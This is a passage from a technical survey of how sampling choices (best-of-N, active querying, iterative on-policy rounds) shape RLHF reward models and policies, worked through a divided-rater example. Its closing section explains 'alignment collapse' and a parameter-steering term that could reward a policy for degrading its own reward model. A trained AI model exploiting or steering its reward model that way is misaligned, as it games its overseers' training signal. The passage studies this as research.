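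The learned reward depends on what limits the scores, such as a penalty or a bound. Suppose three responses are equally common and scores must lie between −2 and 2. The best response gets 2 and the worst gets −2. With best-versus-random pairs and N = 2, the middle response gets 0. With N = 4, pairs of the best and middle responses outnumber pairs of the middle and worst by 19 to 7, and the middle response's score falls to −0.57.

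Pukdee and colleagues prove that, within a bounded convex class of rewards, fits to best-versus-random and best-versus-worst data approach the fits with independent rejected responses as N grows. The mean squared difference between the score gaps is at most c/(N − 1) for best-versus-random data and c·ρ^N for best-versus-worst data, where c is a constant for each case and ρ < 1. The main difference when the rejected response is drawn independently is that it can be better than the chosen one. When individual responses are rare, an independent draw is better with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 20% for N = 4 and 6% for N = 16.

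The bounds are weak at practical values of N. If scores lie between −3 and 3, the constants in the proof make the first bound larger than the largest possible discrepancy until N exceeds at least 270. In the second bound, ρ is at least one minus the probability of drawing the single best response. If that probability is one in a thousand, ρ^16 is still at least 0.98. The theorems therefore support the independent designs as a guide to large N, but guarantee little about best-of-4 data from a language model.

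### Margin and connectivity

With finite data, two quantities determine how well a fit ranks responses in the earlier framework. The *margin* is the true score gap between two responses, and the fit orders them correctly if its error in the gap is smaller than the margin. *Connectivity* measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. It is the smallest ratio, over any two rewards in the class, of the mean squared difference between their score gaps on the training pairs to the same quantity on the test pairs. When connectivity is low, two rewards can agree closely on the training pairs and still disagree on the test pairs.

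Raising N increases the margins roughly in proportion to N, which protects the ranking from estimation error. But the chosen response is also more often the best one available, so fewer comparisons involve middle-ranked responses. If the rejected responses are drawn independently, the comparison graph approaches a star with the best response at its centre. If they are worst-of-N draws, it approaches a single edge between the best and worst responses.

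The star is a much milder problem than the single line. If every response has a free score and the test covers all pairs equally, the star has half the connectivity of comparing every pair equally often, however many responses there are. The single line has zero connectivity because it leaves out the middle responses. Pukdee and colleagues' upper bound for independent draws contains a term that does not shrink with N, so it does not imply that connectivity must go to zero as N grows.

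Large N also hurts because some responses almost never win. With 16 equally common responses, the fourth-worst is the best of two in 2.7% of draws and the best of eight in 0.0014%. In 8,192 comparisons, it would be chosen about 224 times for N = 2 and probably never for N = 8. The data for N = 8 would then contain almost no information about how the worst responses rank among themselves.

Larger margins also make the size of reward gaps harder to estimate, because near-certain choices carry little information about it. Sun and colleagues therefore conclude that raters should compare responses fairly close in reward. For a comparison between responses at the 90th and 50th percentiles, an error of 0.0001 in the choice probability shifts the estimated gap by 0.0008 when N = 4 and by about 0.7 when N = 16. Wide margins suit a developer who only needs the ranking, but a KL-regularised policy also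 depends on accurate gaps.

Pukdee and colleagues combine margin and connectivity into a lower bound on ranking accuracy, in which the estimation error is divided by N² times the connectivity. They recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N with more pairs when labels are plentiful. The bound assumes that the reward class contains the target and that scores in the class have a fixed limit. These assumptions cannot both hold for very large N, because the gaps between the target's scores grow with N.

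They also recommend a base distribution that places more probability mass between the responses whose comparison matters most, because the margin between two responses grows faster when more of the distribution lies between them in rank. For safety, this means sampling many mediocre responses that rank between harmful and acceptable ones. The position of the mass also matters. In each of the first two rows of the table above, 40% of the draws lie between the two responses, but with fresh draws the gap is 4.83 in one row and 1.76 in the other.

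### Experiments on best-of-N data

Synthetic tests with 16 items and a known reward confirmed the trade-off. With few training pairs, larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 matched or beat every larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8. These tests used independent rejected responses, the case the theory covers exactly.

For a more realistic test, Pukdee and colleagues generated responses to UltraFeedback prompts with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, labelled them with an existing reward model, and trained a linear reward on the Llama model's frozen features. N = 16 reached the same accuracy with 2,048 pairs as N = 2 did with 8,192, but required generating twice as many responses in total. Smaller N caught up as the data grew but, unlike in the synthetic test, never overtook larger N. Best-versus-worst pairs beat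 best-versus-random pairs when data were scarce and did about equally well when data were plentiful.

Using N = 16 saves labelling effort only if a rater can pick the best of 16 responses with much less effort than 15 separate comparisons would take. A knockout tournament among 16 responses takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 pools would need 30,720, compared with 8,192 for the N = 2 data. The paper states that a tournament needs at most log₂ N pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds.

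To test the advice on the base distribution, the researchers made responses from selected quality bands more or less common before applying best-of-4 selection, and trained on 512 pairs. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, adding low-scoring responses gave the clearest improvement, while adding high-scoring ones made results substantially worse. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose when they removed medium-scoring responses and fell when they added high-scoring ones. On UltraFeedback, adding responses from the middle or upper bands lowered accuracy. The rule most directly predicts the safety result. The explanation for the math result depends on where the test responses' scores fell, so a developer could not have chosen the band without knowing those scores.

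Pukdee and colleagues also compared four real datasets in their earlier work. They trained the same kind of linear reward on 10,000 pairs from each and tested all four rewards on UltraFeedback pairs labelled by a separate reward model.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
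| SHP (Reddit preferences) | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than Anthropic's data and PKU-SafeRLHF despite its smaller margins, which fits its higher connectivity. UltraFeedback did best, but it also matched the test data. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. PKU-SafeRLHF also did at least as well as Anthropic's data, although its margins and connectivity were both lower.

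### Best-of-N with divided raters

The theory of best-of-N rewards does not cover divided raters, because it assumes a single latent reward without noise. In the running example, 55% of raters rank A top and 45% rank it bottom. Suppose 90% of each group rank B above C, and one random rater judges each pool. The developer samples A, B and C equally often and records best-versus-random pairs. With C's reward set to 0, the learned rewards depend on N as follows.

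| N | Reward of A | Reward of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1.49 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 2.24 | 1.98 |
| Very large | 2.50 | 2.20 |

With the same raters and sampling policy, B leads when N = 2 and A leads when N is 4 or more. When N = 2, the fit ranks responses by their Borda count, which puts B first. A larger pool is more likely to contain a rater's favourite, which the rater then chooses. A is the favourite of 55% of raters, B of 40.5% and C of 4.5%. When every pool contains all three responses, the fit is exact and ranks responses by how many raters put them first, as a plurality election does. If the developer samples some responses more often than others, then as N grows, a response's score approaches the logarithm of the ratio of its first-choice share to its share of μ. A rarely sampled response therefore scores higher than a common one with equally many first choices.

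## Choosing pairs by uncertainty

Temperature and best-of-N selection change the pairs indirectly, through the responses a model produces. Developers can also pick the pairs directly. Because labels are expensive, many algorithms ask raters only about the pairs from which the current reward model should learn most. This is active querying, and it usually runs as a loop:

1. Label a small seed set of random pairs and fit a reward model to it.
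2. Generate a pool of unlabelled pairs and score each one for how informative its label should be.
3. Have raters label the highest-scoring pairs.
4. Refit the reward model to all the labels collected so far, and return to step 2.

The shares w_ij now depend on the fitted rewards, and the fitted rewards depend on the shares. Developers score the pairs in several ways:

- **Label uncertainty** is σ(1 − σ), the variance of the predicted choice and the Fisher information from one comparison. It is largest when the model expects an even split.
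- **Gap variance** is the squared standard error of the gap between two scores, which is proportional to (e_i − e_j)ᵀH⁻¹(e_i − e_j), where H is the Hessian of the loss. For large networks, developers often train several reward models (an ensemble) and measure how much they disagree about the gap. A G-optimal design minimises the largest variance of this kind.
- **Information gain** is the product of label uncertainty and gap variance. Querying by it approximates a D-optimal design, which minimises the volume of the confidence region for all the scores together.

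### Why it saves labels when the model is right

If the Bradley–Terry model holds, the developer can choose pairs purely to reduce variance.

In the population that fits Bradley–Terry exactly, the rewards are 0.80 for A, 1.16 for B and 0 for C. To learn which of A and B is better, a developer might want their gap of 0.36 to be three standard errors from zero. That takes about 610 labels if they are spread equally over the three pairs, or about 290 if all of them go to A–B. A–B also has the most uncertain labels, with a variance of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for A–C and 0.18 for B–C.

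### What the same loop does in the running example

The raters in the running example produce the same fitted rewards under equal shares, so the loop starts the same way. With a seed set of 1,000 labels on each pair, B leads A by 0.36 with a standard error of 0.05, and label uncertainty again selects A–B. This time the extra labels don't confirm B's lead, because 55% of raters prefer A.

The first-order condition gives the point at which the order changes. When A and B have equal scores, the model predicts 0.50 for A–B, a misfit of +0.05, and the same probability q for A over C and for B over C. If A–B has share w and the other pairs have share u each, the condition becomes

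0.05w = u(q − 0.55) = u(0.90 − q).

So q = 0.725 and w = 3.5u, which gives A–B 3.5/5.5, or about 64%, of the labels. The loop reaches this share after 2,500 queries, all on A–B. The table shows the fit at several A–B shares, with the remaining labels split evenly between the other two pairs and C's reward set to 0.

| Share of labels on A–B | Rewards of A, B | Fitted probability of A over C (true value 0.55) |
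|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.80, 1.16 | 0.69 |
| 50% | 0.91, 1.03 | 0.71 |
| 64% | 0.97, 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 1.02, 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 1.06, 0.88 | 0.74 |

If the model were right, a lead of nearly seven standard errors would almost never disappear as data accumulated. Here it disappears because the loop changes the quantity the fit estimates.

Meanwhile the error on A–C grows. Label uncertainty depends only on the model's predictions, so a pair that the model predicts confidently and wrongly gets a low score. A hundred random labels on A–C would give an estimate of its probability with a standard error of 0.05 and reveal the error, but the loop never collects them.

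Other scoring rules lead to other limits. The next table shows the limit for each rule, where the shares and the fitted rewards are consistent with each other. The last rule, discussed below, divides the standard error of a gap by the size of the gap.

| Pair queried next | Long-run shares of A–B, A–C, B–C | Rewards of A, B |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.80, 1.16 |
| Largest label uncertainty | nearly 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.07, 0.87 |
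| Largest gap variance | 28%, 32%, 40% | 0.83, 1.29 |
| Largest information gain | 37%, 34%, 29% | 0.77, 1.06 |
| Largest standard error relative to the gap | 98%, 0%, 2% | 2.40, 2.20 |

Choosing pairs by gap variance puts the most labels on B–C, because each label on a lopsided pair adds little information and the gap stays uncertain for longer. This widens B's lead. Choosing by label uncertainty concentrates labels on the near-tie and ranks A first. Two developers with the same raters and unlimited budgets can therefore deploy different responses if they define uncertainty differently.

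### What the published guarantees assume

Chen, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* that theoretical work on adaptive sampling has mostly assumed structured preferences such as Bradley–Terry. The main algorithms for active reward learning also make this assumption. Under it, the optimum of some objectives does not depend on sampling, an invariance the paper calls fragile.

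*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* starts from a pool of prompts with two responses each and tries to predict the preferred response in every pair. It argues that G- and D-optimal designs allocate labels badly because they depend only on the width of the confidence interval for each reward gap. The order of a pair is already settled if its interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, while a pair with a narrow interval that contains zero still needs labels. The paper's criterion therefore divides the standard error of each gap by the size of the gap, and the ideal allocation minimises the largest such ratio over all pairs.

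The paper proves a bound on the number of labels needed, which it describes as the first for this problem that depends on how close the pairs are to ties. The bound's leading term matches a lower bound up to a constant that depends on the largest gap. In experiments on real and synthetic data, the paper's algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods. The proof assumes that the true choice probabilities follow the fitted model and that no gap is exactly zero.

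In the running example, always querying the pair with the largest ratio gives the last row of the table. As A–B labels accumulate, the fitted gap between A and B shrinks towards zero, which raises the ratio, so the rule requests more A–B labels until A scores higher than B. The final scores agree with the majority on all three pairs, unlike those from equal shares. But the rule stops querying A–C, and the model predicts that 92% of raters prefer A to C when 55% do. This error matters even though the order is right, because the size of the A–C score gap affects a policy trained with a KL penalty.

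*Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (2025) queries the prompt and response pair with the greatest uncertainty and updates its reward estimate without refitting on all past data. Its final reward is the average of every round's estimate. With passively collected data, the bound on the policy's loss contains a concentratability coefficient, which measures how poorly the data cover the responses that matter. Active selection removes this coefficient because it limits uncertainty in every feature direction. However, the reward model is linear in fixed features, so the guarantee doesn't cover a true reward that can't be written that way. In the earlier length example, the estimated slope would still depend on which lengths the developer compared, even after uncertainty about it became very small.

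*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) selects prompts for labelling. This is milder than selecting pairs when the pairs for each prompt still come from the same sampling policy. If the reward model could fit every prompt separately, labelling one prompt more often would make its scores more precise without changing the values they converge to. A real reward model shares features across prompts, so extra labels on hard prompts can also move the scores on easy ones.

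### A sampler built from the policy

*PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) derives a sampling rule from the goal of training a better policy. An update that improves the fit to choices may do little to raise the average reward, and vice versa. Under this sampling rule, the update that fits choices points in nearly the same direction as the update that raises the average reward.

The sampler uses the reward implied by the current policy, r = λ log(π/π_ref), where λ is the weight on the KL penalty (1/β in the notation used so far). Half the time, it draws both responses from π. Otherwise, it draws one response from a policy moved away from the reference and the other from a policy moved towards it. These two policies have logits (1 + λ)h_π − λh_ref and (1 − λ)h_π + λh_ref, where h_π and h_ref are the logits of π and π_ref. They approximate policies proportional to π·exp(r) and π·exp(−r).

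Write Δ for r_i − r_j. In the exact version of the sampler, a pair's share is proportional to

π_i π_j (2 + e^Δ + e^(−Δ)) = π_i π_j / [σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ))].

The sampler draws lopsided pairs more often than π alone would, which is the opposite of querying by label uncertainty. A lopsided pair contributes little to the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss because σ is nearly flat there, and drawing it more often cancels this effect. Feng and colleagues prove that the gradient of the loss then matches the gradient of the true objective, apart from a second-order error. They also prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to d/n, for d parameters and n labels, whatever the true reward is.

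Both results assume that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the second also assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. The objective in the proof is undefined without a true reward. In the running example, if the policy produces A, B and C equally often and the sampler's reward agrees with the fitted one, the shares are 28%, 32% and 40%, the same as under the gap-variance rule, and B's lead is 0.46 instead of 0.36.

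Feng and colleagues tested the method by aligning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO. The objective was the average reward minus λ times the KL divergence, with λ set to 0.1. The results are from the second round of an iterative run.

| Source of the pairs | Reward | KL from reference | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both from the current policy | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of 8 by the policy's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
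| One from the current policy, one from the reference | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| Interpolated sampler | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

The interpolated sampler reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training and labelling, but it needs three generation passes per pair on average, compared with two for ordinary sampling. A reward model supplied all the labels under the Bradley–Terry assumption, so the experiment has no rater misfit and doesn't test how the sampler behaves when raters are divided.

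### Pairs that the algorithm never queries

*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) studies ranking in educational assessment, where teachers compare pairs of student essays. The model keeps a probability distribution over the essays' scores. The paper compares choosing pairs by label uncertainty with three "knowledge gradient" rules, which simulate both outcomes of a comparison and estimate how much it would change the ranking or make it more certain.

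The distribution over scores provably concentrates on the true scores even when each query depends on earlier answers, provided that choices follow Bradley–Terry and every pair keeps a positive long-run share of the comparisons. Greedy rules can violate the second condition. After 450 comparisons among 15 items, choosing pairs by label uncertainty had covered only 49% of the pairs, and choosing them to maximise the separation between scores had covered 66%.

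The paper's remedy is ε-greedy exploration, which replaces a fraction ε of queries with random pairs. With ε = 0.2, coverage rose to 72% and 81%, but the greedy rules ranked the items as accurately, or slightly more so, without exploration. Label uncertainty was the best rule at low and moderate noise, while the separation rule ranked items better at the highest noise level.

Leaving some pairs with few or no comparisons did no harm there because each simulated item had a single underlying ability, so the skipped comparisons would have agreed with those the rule made. In another test, Jayasinghe and colleagues replaced 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses. About 4% of item pairs ended up in the wrong order with or without this change. Coin tosses shrink the gaps between scores, as the indifferent half of the pooled raters did, so this test does not show how the rules behave when raters disagree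 about the order.

### Mixing in random pairs

Random queries keep the comparison graph connected and provide labels that can expose misfit, but they do not fix the target. In the running example, suppose a fraction ε of queries goes to random pairs and the rest to A–B. A–B then receives a share 1 − 2ε/3 of all queries, so B stays ahead only if ε exceeds about 55%. With ε = 0.2, A–B receives 87% of queries and A wins.

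The random labels are more useful if the developer keeps them out of training and compares them with the model's predictions. Each random label costs as much as an active one, so this check reduces the saving from active selection. The check detects misfit but doesn't determine which comparison distribution the reward should represent.

### Reweighting to a fixed target

A developer who has chosen a target distribution can correct for the choice of queries by importance weighting, as with off-policy pairs. This is straightforward when raters can label the same pair many times. But when labelled pairs leave the pool, the selection probabilities change at every step and simple importance weights are biased.

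Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derive weights that account for this. For a pool of N items and M labels in total, the weight on the m-th label is

1 + [(N − M)/(N − m)] · [1/((N − m + 1)q_m) − 1],

where q_m is the probability with which the algorithm chose that item. With random selection every weight is 1. For a pool of 10,000 pairs and 1,000 labels, a first query that was ten times as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.19, and one that was a fifth as likely gets 4.6. As the labels approach the whole pool, all the weights approach 1, because the choice of pairs no longer matters.

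Farquhar and colleagues prove that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on the whole population, and converges to it, provided every unlabelled item always has some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the top-scoring pairs doesn't meet this condition. Developers can meet it by turning the scores into selection probabilities or by mixing in random choices.

The correction restores the estimate for the pool, so the developer must still decide which policy generates the pool. It can also increase the variance, depending on the queries. Suppose the target in the running example is equal shares. With weights, the ε = 0.2 rule estimates the A–B gap with about 50% more variance than random pairs do, so active querying with this rule wastes labels. A better plan sends 56% of the queries to A–B, 26% to A–C and 18% to B–C. With weights, this plan has about 19% less variance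 than random pairs and keeps B's lead at 0.36. Without weights, the lead would shrink to 0.06.

Farquhar and colleagues found that their bias-correcting weights improved linear regression but could make neural networks worse. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* (2021) describes their explanation. Active learning selects difficult examples, which raises the training loss above the population loss, while overfitting lowers it. These two biases partly cancel, so removing only the first leaves the effect of overfitting. The same explanation applies to a large reward model trained on few labels. When labels are plentiful, as in the running example, overfitting is small but the shift in the target remains, so there is less reason to skip the correction.

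### Fixing the quantity before collecting data

The remaining approach is to write the target as a formula in the true preference probabilities and choose pairs only to estimate its value accurately. Frauen and colleagues do this for leaderboards. Their targets include the least-squares scores described earlier, which put B ahead of A in the running example.

Scores computed directly from a model's predicted probabilities contain the model's errors, so they are corrected using the labels. For each labelled pair, the correction takes the difference between the label and the predicted probability, multiplies it by how strongly the scores depend on that prediction, and divides by the probability that the pair was labelled. This division gives rarely queried pairs more weight when they appear, so the target does not depend on how often each pair is queried.

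In simulations with 1,000 prompts, the 95% confidence intervals for Bradley–Terry scores contained the true values in 90% of runs with the correction and 9% without it. At 2,000 prompts, coverage was 85% and 7%, so the corrected intervals were still somewhat too narrow.

The acquisition rule minimises the sum of the scores' variances for a given budget. It divides each pair's contribution to that sum by the pair's cost, and labels the pair with a probability proportional to the square root of the result, subject to a chosen minimum. Frauen and colleagues explain that the rule favours pairs on which raters disagree and pairs that strongly influence the scores. These two effects conflict for Bradley–Terry scores. As P approaches 0 or 1, raters disagree less, but the log-odds change faster, so the pair's influence grows more quickly than disagreement falls. When all pairs cost the same, the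 labelling probability is therefore proportional to 1/√(P(1 − P)).

In the running example, this rule sends 45% of the labels to B–C and 27% to each of the other pairs. If the target is the Borda score, every pair has the same influence, and the rule sends only 23% to B–C and 38% to each of the others. The most informative pairs therefore depend on the quantity the developer wants to estimate.

The gains are modest. With equal costs, the best allocation for Bradley–Terry scores in the running example reduces the total variance by about 6% compared with random pairs. Frauen and colleagues found a similar improvement in simulations with a budget of 2,000 labels, where the mean squared error (times 100) fell from 2.97 to 2.86 for Bradley–Terry scores and from 0.141 to 0.130 for Borda scores. The two policies' confidence intervals overlap widely in both cases.

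Fixing the target reduces precision when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. In data that followed the model exactly, an estimator that assumed the model was more precise than the projection because it could combine direct and indirect comparisons freely. When the data departed from the model, the projection had lower error.

Very small labelling probabilities make the correction unstable, because a pair that was unlikely to be labelled gets a large weight when it is. The guarantee also assumes that the labelling probabilities stay fixed while the data come in, whereas the loop at the start of this section changes them. A developer can meet this condition by fitting a model to a pilot batch, setting the probabilities from its predictions, and leaving them unchanged for the main batch.

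## Repeated rounds of data collection and training

After a round of RLHF, the policy no longer produces the responses to which its reward model was fitted. Developers therefore often sample new pairs from the current policy, have raters label them, refit the reward, train the policy on it and repeat the process. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) lists Llama 2, Gemini and the assistant that Bai and colleagues described in 2022 as examples.

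In each round, the current policy generates the pairs that raters compare, the reward is fitted to those comparisons, and the next policy is trained on that reward. If the Bradley–Terry model is misspecified, the best-fitting reward depends on which pairs are compared, so it changes from round to round even if the raters' preferences stay the same.

### Six rounds of the running example

Suppose the first policy produces A, B and C equally often. In each round, the developer draws both responses of every pair from the current policy, collects unlimited labels and refits the reward. The policy is then updated with the current policy as the reference and β = 1, so that

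π_next ∝ π · exp(r).

The table shows the policy that generates the pairs in each round and the reward fitted to them, with C's reward set to 0.

| Round | Policy's shares of A, B, C | Rewards of A, B | B's lead over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 0.80, 1.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 35%, 50%, 16% | 1.10, 1.15 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 38%, 57%, 6% | 1.22, 1.11 | −0.11 |
| 4 | 42%, 56%, 2% | 1.21, 1.03 | −0.17 |
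| 5 | 46%, 53%, 1% | 1.13, 0.94 | −0.19 |
| 6 | 51%, 48%, 0.2% | 1.04, 0.84 | −0.20 |

The first two fits give B a higher reward than A because of B's wins over C. Training on these rewards makes C rare. A's reward exceeds B's once C's share drops below 1/8, which happens between the second and third rounds. B remains more common than A until round 6 because the first two rewards favoured it.

From then on, A's odds against B grow by about 22% per round. By round 17, A makes up more than 90% of the policy's output, although only 55% of raters prefer it to B.

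The loop converges to A from any starting policy that produces all three responses. Whatever the sampling policy, A's win rate exceeds C's by at least 0.05. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so a win-rate difference of 0.05 requires a score gap of at least 0.2. The odds of sampling C rather than A therefore fall by at least 18% in every round. C's share shrinks towards zero, and A eventually scores higher than B in every round.

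B's lead over C in learned reward also shrinks gradually, from 1.16 in the first round to 0.15 in round 17. By then B and C are compared almost only with A, and each beats A 45% of the time, so the fit gives them nearly the same score. It predicts that raters choose B over C 54% of the time, when the true figure is 90%.

### A general update rule

Chen and colleagues study a wider family of such loops. Their main analysis uses identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method that trains the policy directly on preferences and does not use the Bradley–Terry model. IPO maximises the probability that a response from the policy beats a draw from μ, minus the KL penalty. The solution is

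π ∝ π_ref · exp(β W), where W_i = Σ_j μ_j P_ij.

W_i is the win rate of response i against μ, so IPO in effect uses the win rate as the reward. A Bradley–Terry fit to pairs drawn independently from μ ranks responses by the same win rates, so the two methods give the same order, and both can put a Condorcet winner second. But by the slope argument above, the Bradley–Terry gap between two responses is always at least four times the win-rate gap. With equal shares in the running example, B leads A by 0.083 in win rate and by 0.36 in Bradley–Terry score.

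Chen and colleagues then let the policy of each round affect the next round in two ways:

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) · exp(β P μ_t), with μ_t = λ π_t + (1 − λ) π_0.

Here P μ_t is the list of win rates against μ_t. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, controls how closely the reference follows the current policy. At α = 0 the reference stays fixed at π_ref, and at α = 1 it is always the latest policy. A share λ of the samples is drawn on-policy, and the rest come from a fixed distribution π_0. In the version for direct preference optimisation, the Bradley–Terry reward fitted to pairs from μ_t replaces the win rates. The loop in the table is this version with α = β = λ = 1. With the same settings, the IPO loop also reverses the order of A and B, but not until round 7, because its gaps are smaller.

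Mixing in enough old data changes which response the policy converges to. If the reference still follows the policy and π_0 is uniform, C's share of μ_t never falls below (1 − λ)/3. When λ is below 5/8, that floor is above 1/8, so B outscores A in every round and the policy converges to B. When λ is above 5/8, the policy converges to A. Replacing 30% of the on-policy draws with uniform ones therefore leads to A, while replacing 40% leads to B.

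A fixed reference prevents the policy from converging to a single response. With fully on-policy pairs, a uniform reference and β = 1, the policy settles at about 41% A, 43% B and 16% C, and B's reward stays about 0.05 above A's. With β = 2, it settles with C near 8%, and A's reward is about 0.08 above B's. The order changes when β is about 1.3. Developers usually regard β as the strength of optimisation, but it also affects which of A and B gets the higher reward.

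### Concentration

Chen and colleagues prove several results about how far such policies concentrate. They start with a single round and strongly transitive preferences. Preferences are strongly transitive if, whenever i ranks above j and j above k, raters prefer i to k at least as often as they prefer i to j or j to k. All Bradley–Terry preferences are strongly transitive, but those in the running example are not, because raters prefer A to C only 55% of the time and B to C 90% of the time.

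Under strong transitivity, IPO ranks responses correctly whatever the sampling policy. Moving the sampling policy towards better responses widens IPO's gap between responses i and j if i's advantage over j is larger against strong opponents. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 1, 0 and −4. The best response's win rate exceeds the middle one's by 0.231 against either of those two, but only by 0.011 against the worst response, which both nearly always beat. The average difference is 0.158 under uniform sampling and rises to 0.231 as the probability of sampling the worst response falls to zero. IPO's gap therefore grows by almost half, while a Bradley–Terry fit would give a gap of 1 in both cases.

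The paper argues that this pattern is common in language models, where a few good responses compete and a long tail of others loses to all of them. Its sufficient condition is easy to meet when the tail is long and clearly worse. For example, if 10 of 10,000 responses are good and the rest score at least 6 points lower, the good responses need only be 0.03 apart in score.

The corresponding result for direct preference optimisation is weaker. It applies only to small changes in the sampling policy, and its proof neglects a term that is small only when the scores are far apart. Under those conditions, sampling more of the lowest-scoring response reduces a weighted sum of the score gaps. In the running example, raising C's share from one third to 80% reduces this sum, but only because A's gap over C falls from 0.80 to 0.38, while B's gap rises from 1.16 to 1.78.

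Over many rounds, concentration can become collapse. If preferences are strictly strongly transitive (a slightly stronger condition) and α = 1, the policy converges to the single best response. If α is below 1, the best response eventually has a share of at least

1 − 1/(exp(βλδ / (2(1 − α))) − 1),

where δ is the smallest difference between the win rates of neighbouring responses in the ranking, counting only the off-policy opponents. With βλ = 1 and δ = 0.1, the bound is negative at α = 0.9 and 99.3% at α = 0.99.

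This bound does not establish Chen and colleagues' conclusion that more on-policy sampling pushes the policy towards collapse. Because δ contains the factor 1 − λ, the exponent is proportional to λ(1 − λ), which is largest when half the draws are on-policy and zero when all of them are.

### Oscillation and convergence

When preferences form a cycle, the loop may never settle. Chen and colleagues take three responses in which each beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, with uniform π_ref and π_0. The uniform policy is then a fixed point, but IPO's policy oscillates around it whenever

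α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

For direct preference optimisation, the second term is 16 times as large, because its score gaps near a tie are four times the win-rate gaps. If a = 1/6, each response beats the next with probability 2/3. In that case, with a fixed reference, IPO oscillates when βλ exceeds 10.4 and direct preference optimisation oscillates when it exceeds 2.6. These thresholds fall to 4.5 and 1.1 at α = 0.9, and at α = 1 any amount of on-policy sampling causes oscillation.

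IPO is guaranteed to converge to a single policy from any start if

α + (βλ/2) · ‖P − 1/2‖ < 1,

where ‖P − 1/2‖ is the largest factor by which the table of preferences, measured from 1/2, can stretch a vector. In the running example this factor is 0.41, so with a fixed reference IPO converges for any βλ below 4.9. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the cycle with a = 1/6 it covers βλ up to 6.9, well short of the 10.4 at which oscillation starts.

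The guarantee for direct preference optimisation covers a much narrower range of β, because its score gaps can change quickly when a response becomes rare. With three responses, a uniform π_0, half the draws on-policy and a fixed reference, it requires β below 0.014. In the running example, the loops with fixed references still settle when β is 1 or 2, far outside that range.

To test the theory, Chen and colleagues built preference tables from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored 35,331 responses on five attributes such as helpfulness and verbosity. They used 7,497 sets of four responses to the same prompt. For each pair of responses in a set, they picked one attribute at random and used σ to convert the difference between the two responses' scores on it to a probability. This produced 4,924 strongly transitive tables and 118 cyclic ones. They excluded the remaining third, which would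 include a table like the running example's.

They then ran the update rule for 3,000 rounds on each table. In one cyclic table, the policy converged when α and βλ were both small, and it oscillated at α = 0.9 with βλ = 0.4 and at α = 0.45 with βλ = 8. In a strongly transitive table, the policy put all its probability on the best response at α = 0.95. Averaged over all tables, oscillation or concentration increased as α or βλ rose. When the researchers varied β and λ separately, however, more on-policy sampling slightly increased the final entropy, meaning less concentration, for both IPO and direct preference optimisation. One possible reason is that, with only four responses, there is no long tail that the policy could stop sampling.

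These experiments apply the formula to small tables and do not train a language model. The way the tables were made also probably makes cycles more common, because the procedure uses a single attribute for each pair, while a pool of raters who care about different attributes would average over those attributes on every pair.

### How a policy steers its next reward model

In all these loops, each round of training maximises the current reward without accounting for how the new policy will affect the next reward. Gauthier and colleagues work out what changes when training accounts for that effect. They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy is chosen first, taking into account how the reward model will change when it is refitted to the data the policy generates.

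Differentiating the policy's objective through the refit gives two terms. One is the ordinary policy gradient. The other, which they call the parameter-steering term, describes how a change in the policy's responses moves the reward model's parameters. Together the terms are equivalent to ordinary training on an "effective reward",

r(y) + ⟨g, I(y)⟩.

I(y) is the shift in the fitted parameters when response y gets slightly more weight in the training data, the same kind of quantity as in the earlier formula for dr/dε. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that raises the average reward of the policy's responses. The added term is therefore how much the policy's average reward would rise after the refit if the policy produced y more often.

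Standard iterative RLHF leaves this term out, and Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure *alignment collapse*. The reward model overrates some responses that its data cover poorly, and the policy learns to produce them. Refitting the reward model may correct the error, but by then the policy can switch to other poorly covered responses. According to them, a policy trained to account for the refit avoids overrated responses because their high scores will not last.

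This argument depends on the refit correcting errors. The exact steering term favours any response that raises future scores, including responses that do so by making the reward model less accurate. The method that the researchers propose, foresighted policy optimisation, is safer in this respect because it uses a simplified term. It considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score, and it leaves out the inverse Hessian. For a response i compared with j, the simplified correction is

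(P_ij − σ(r_i − r_j)) · ⟨∇r_i, ∇(r_i − r_j)⟩,

where the gradients are taken with respect to the reward model's parameters. The first factor is the misfit, so the correction lowers the effective reward of responses that the model overrates and raises that of responses it underrates.

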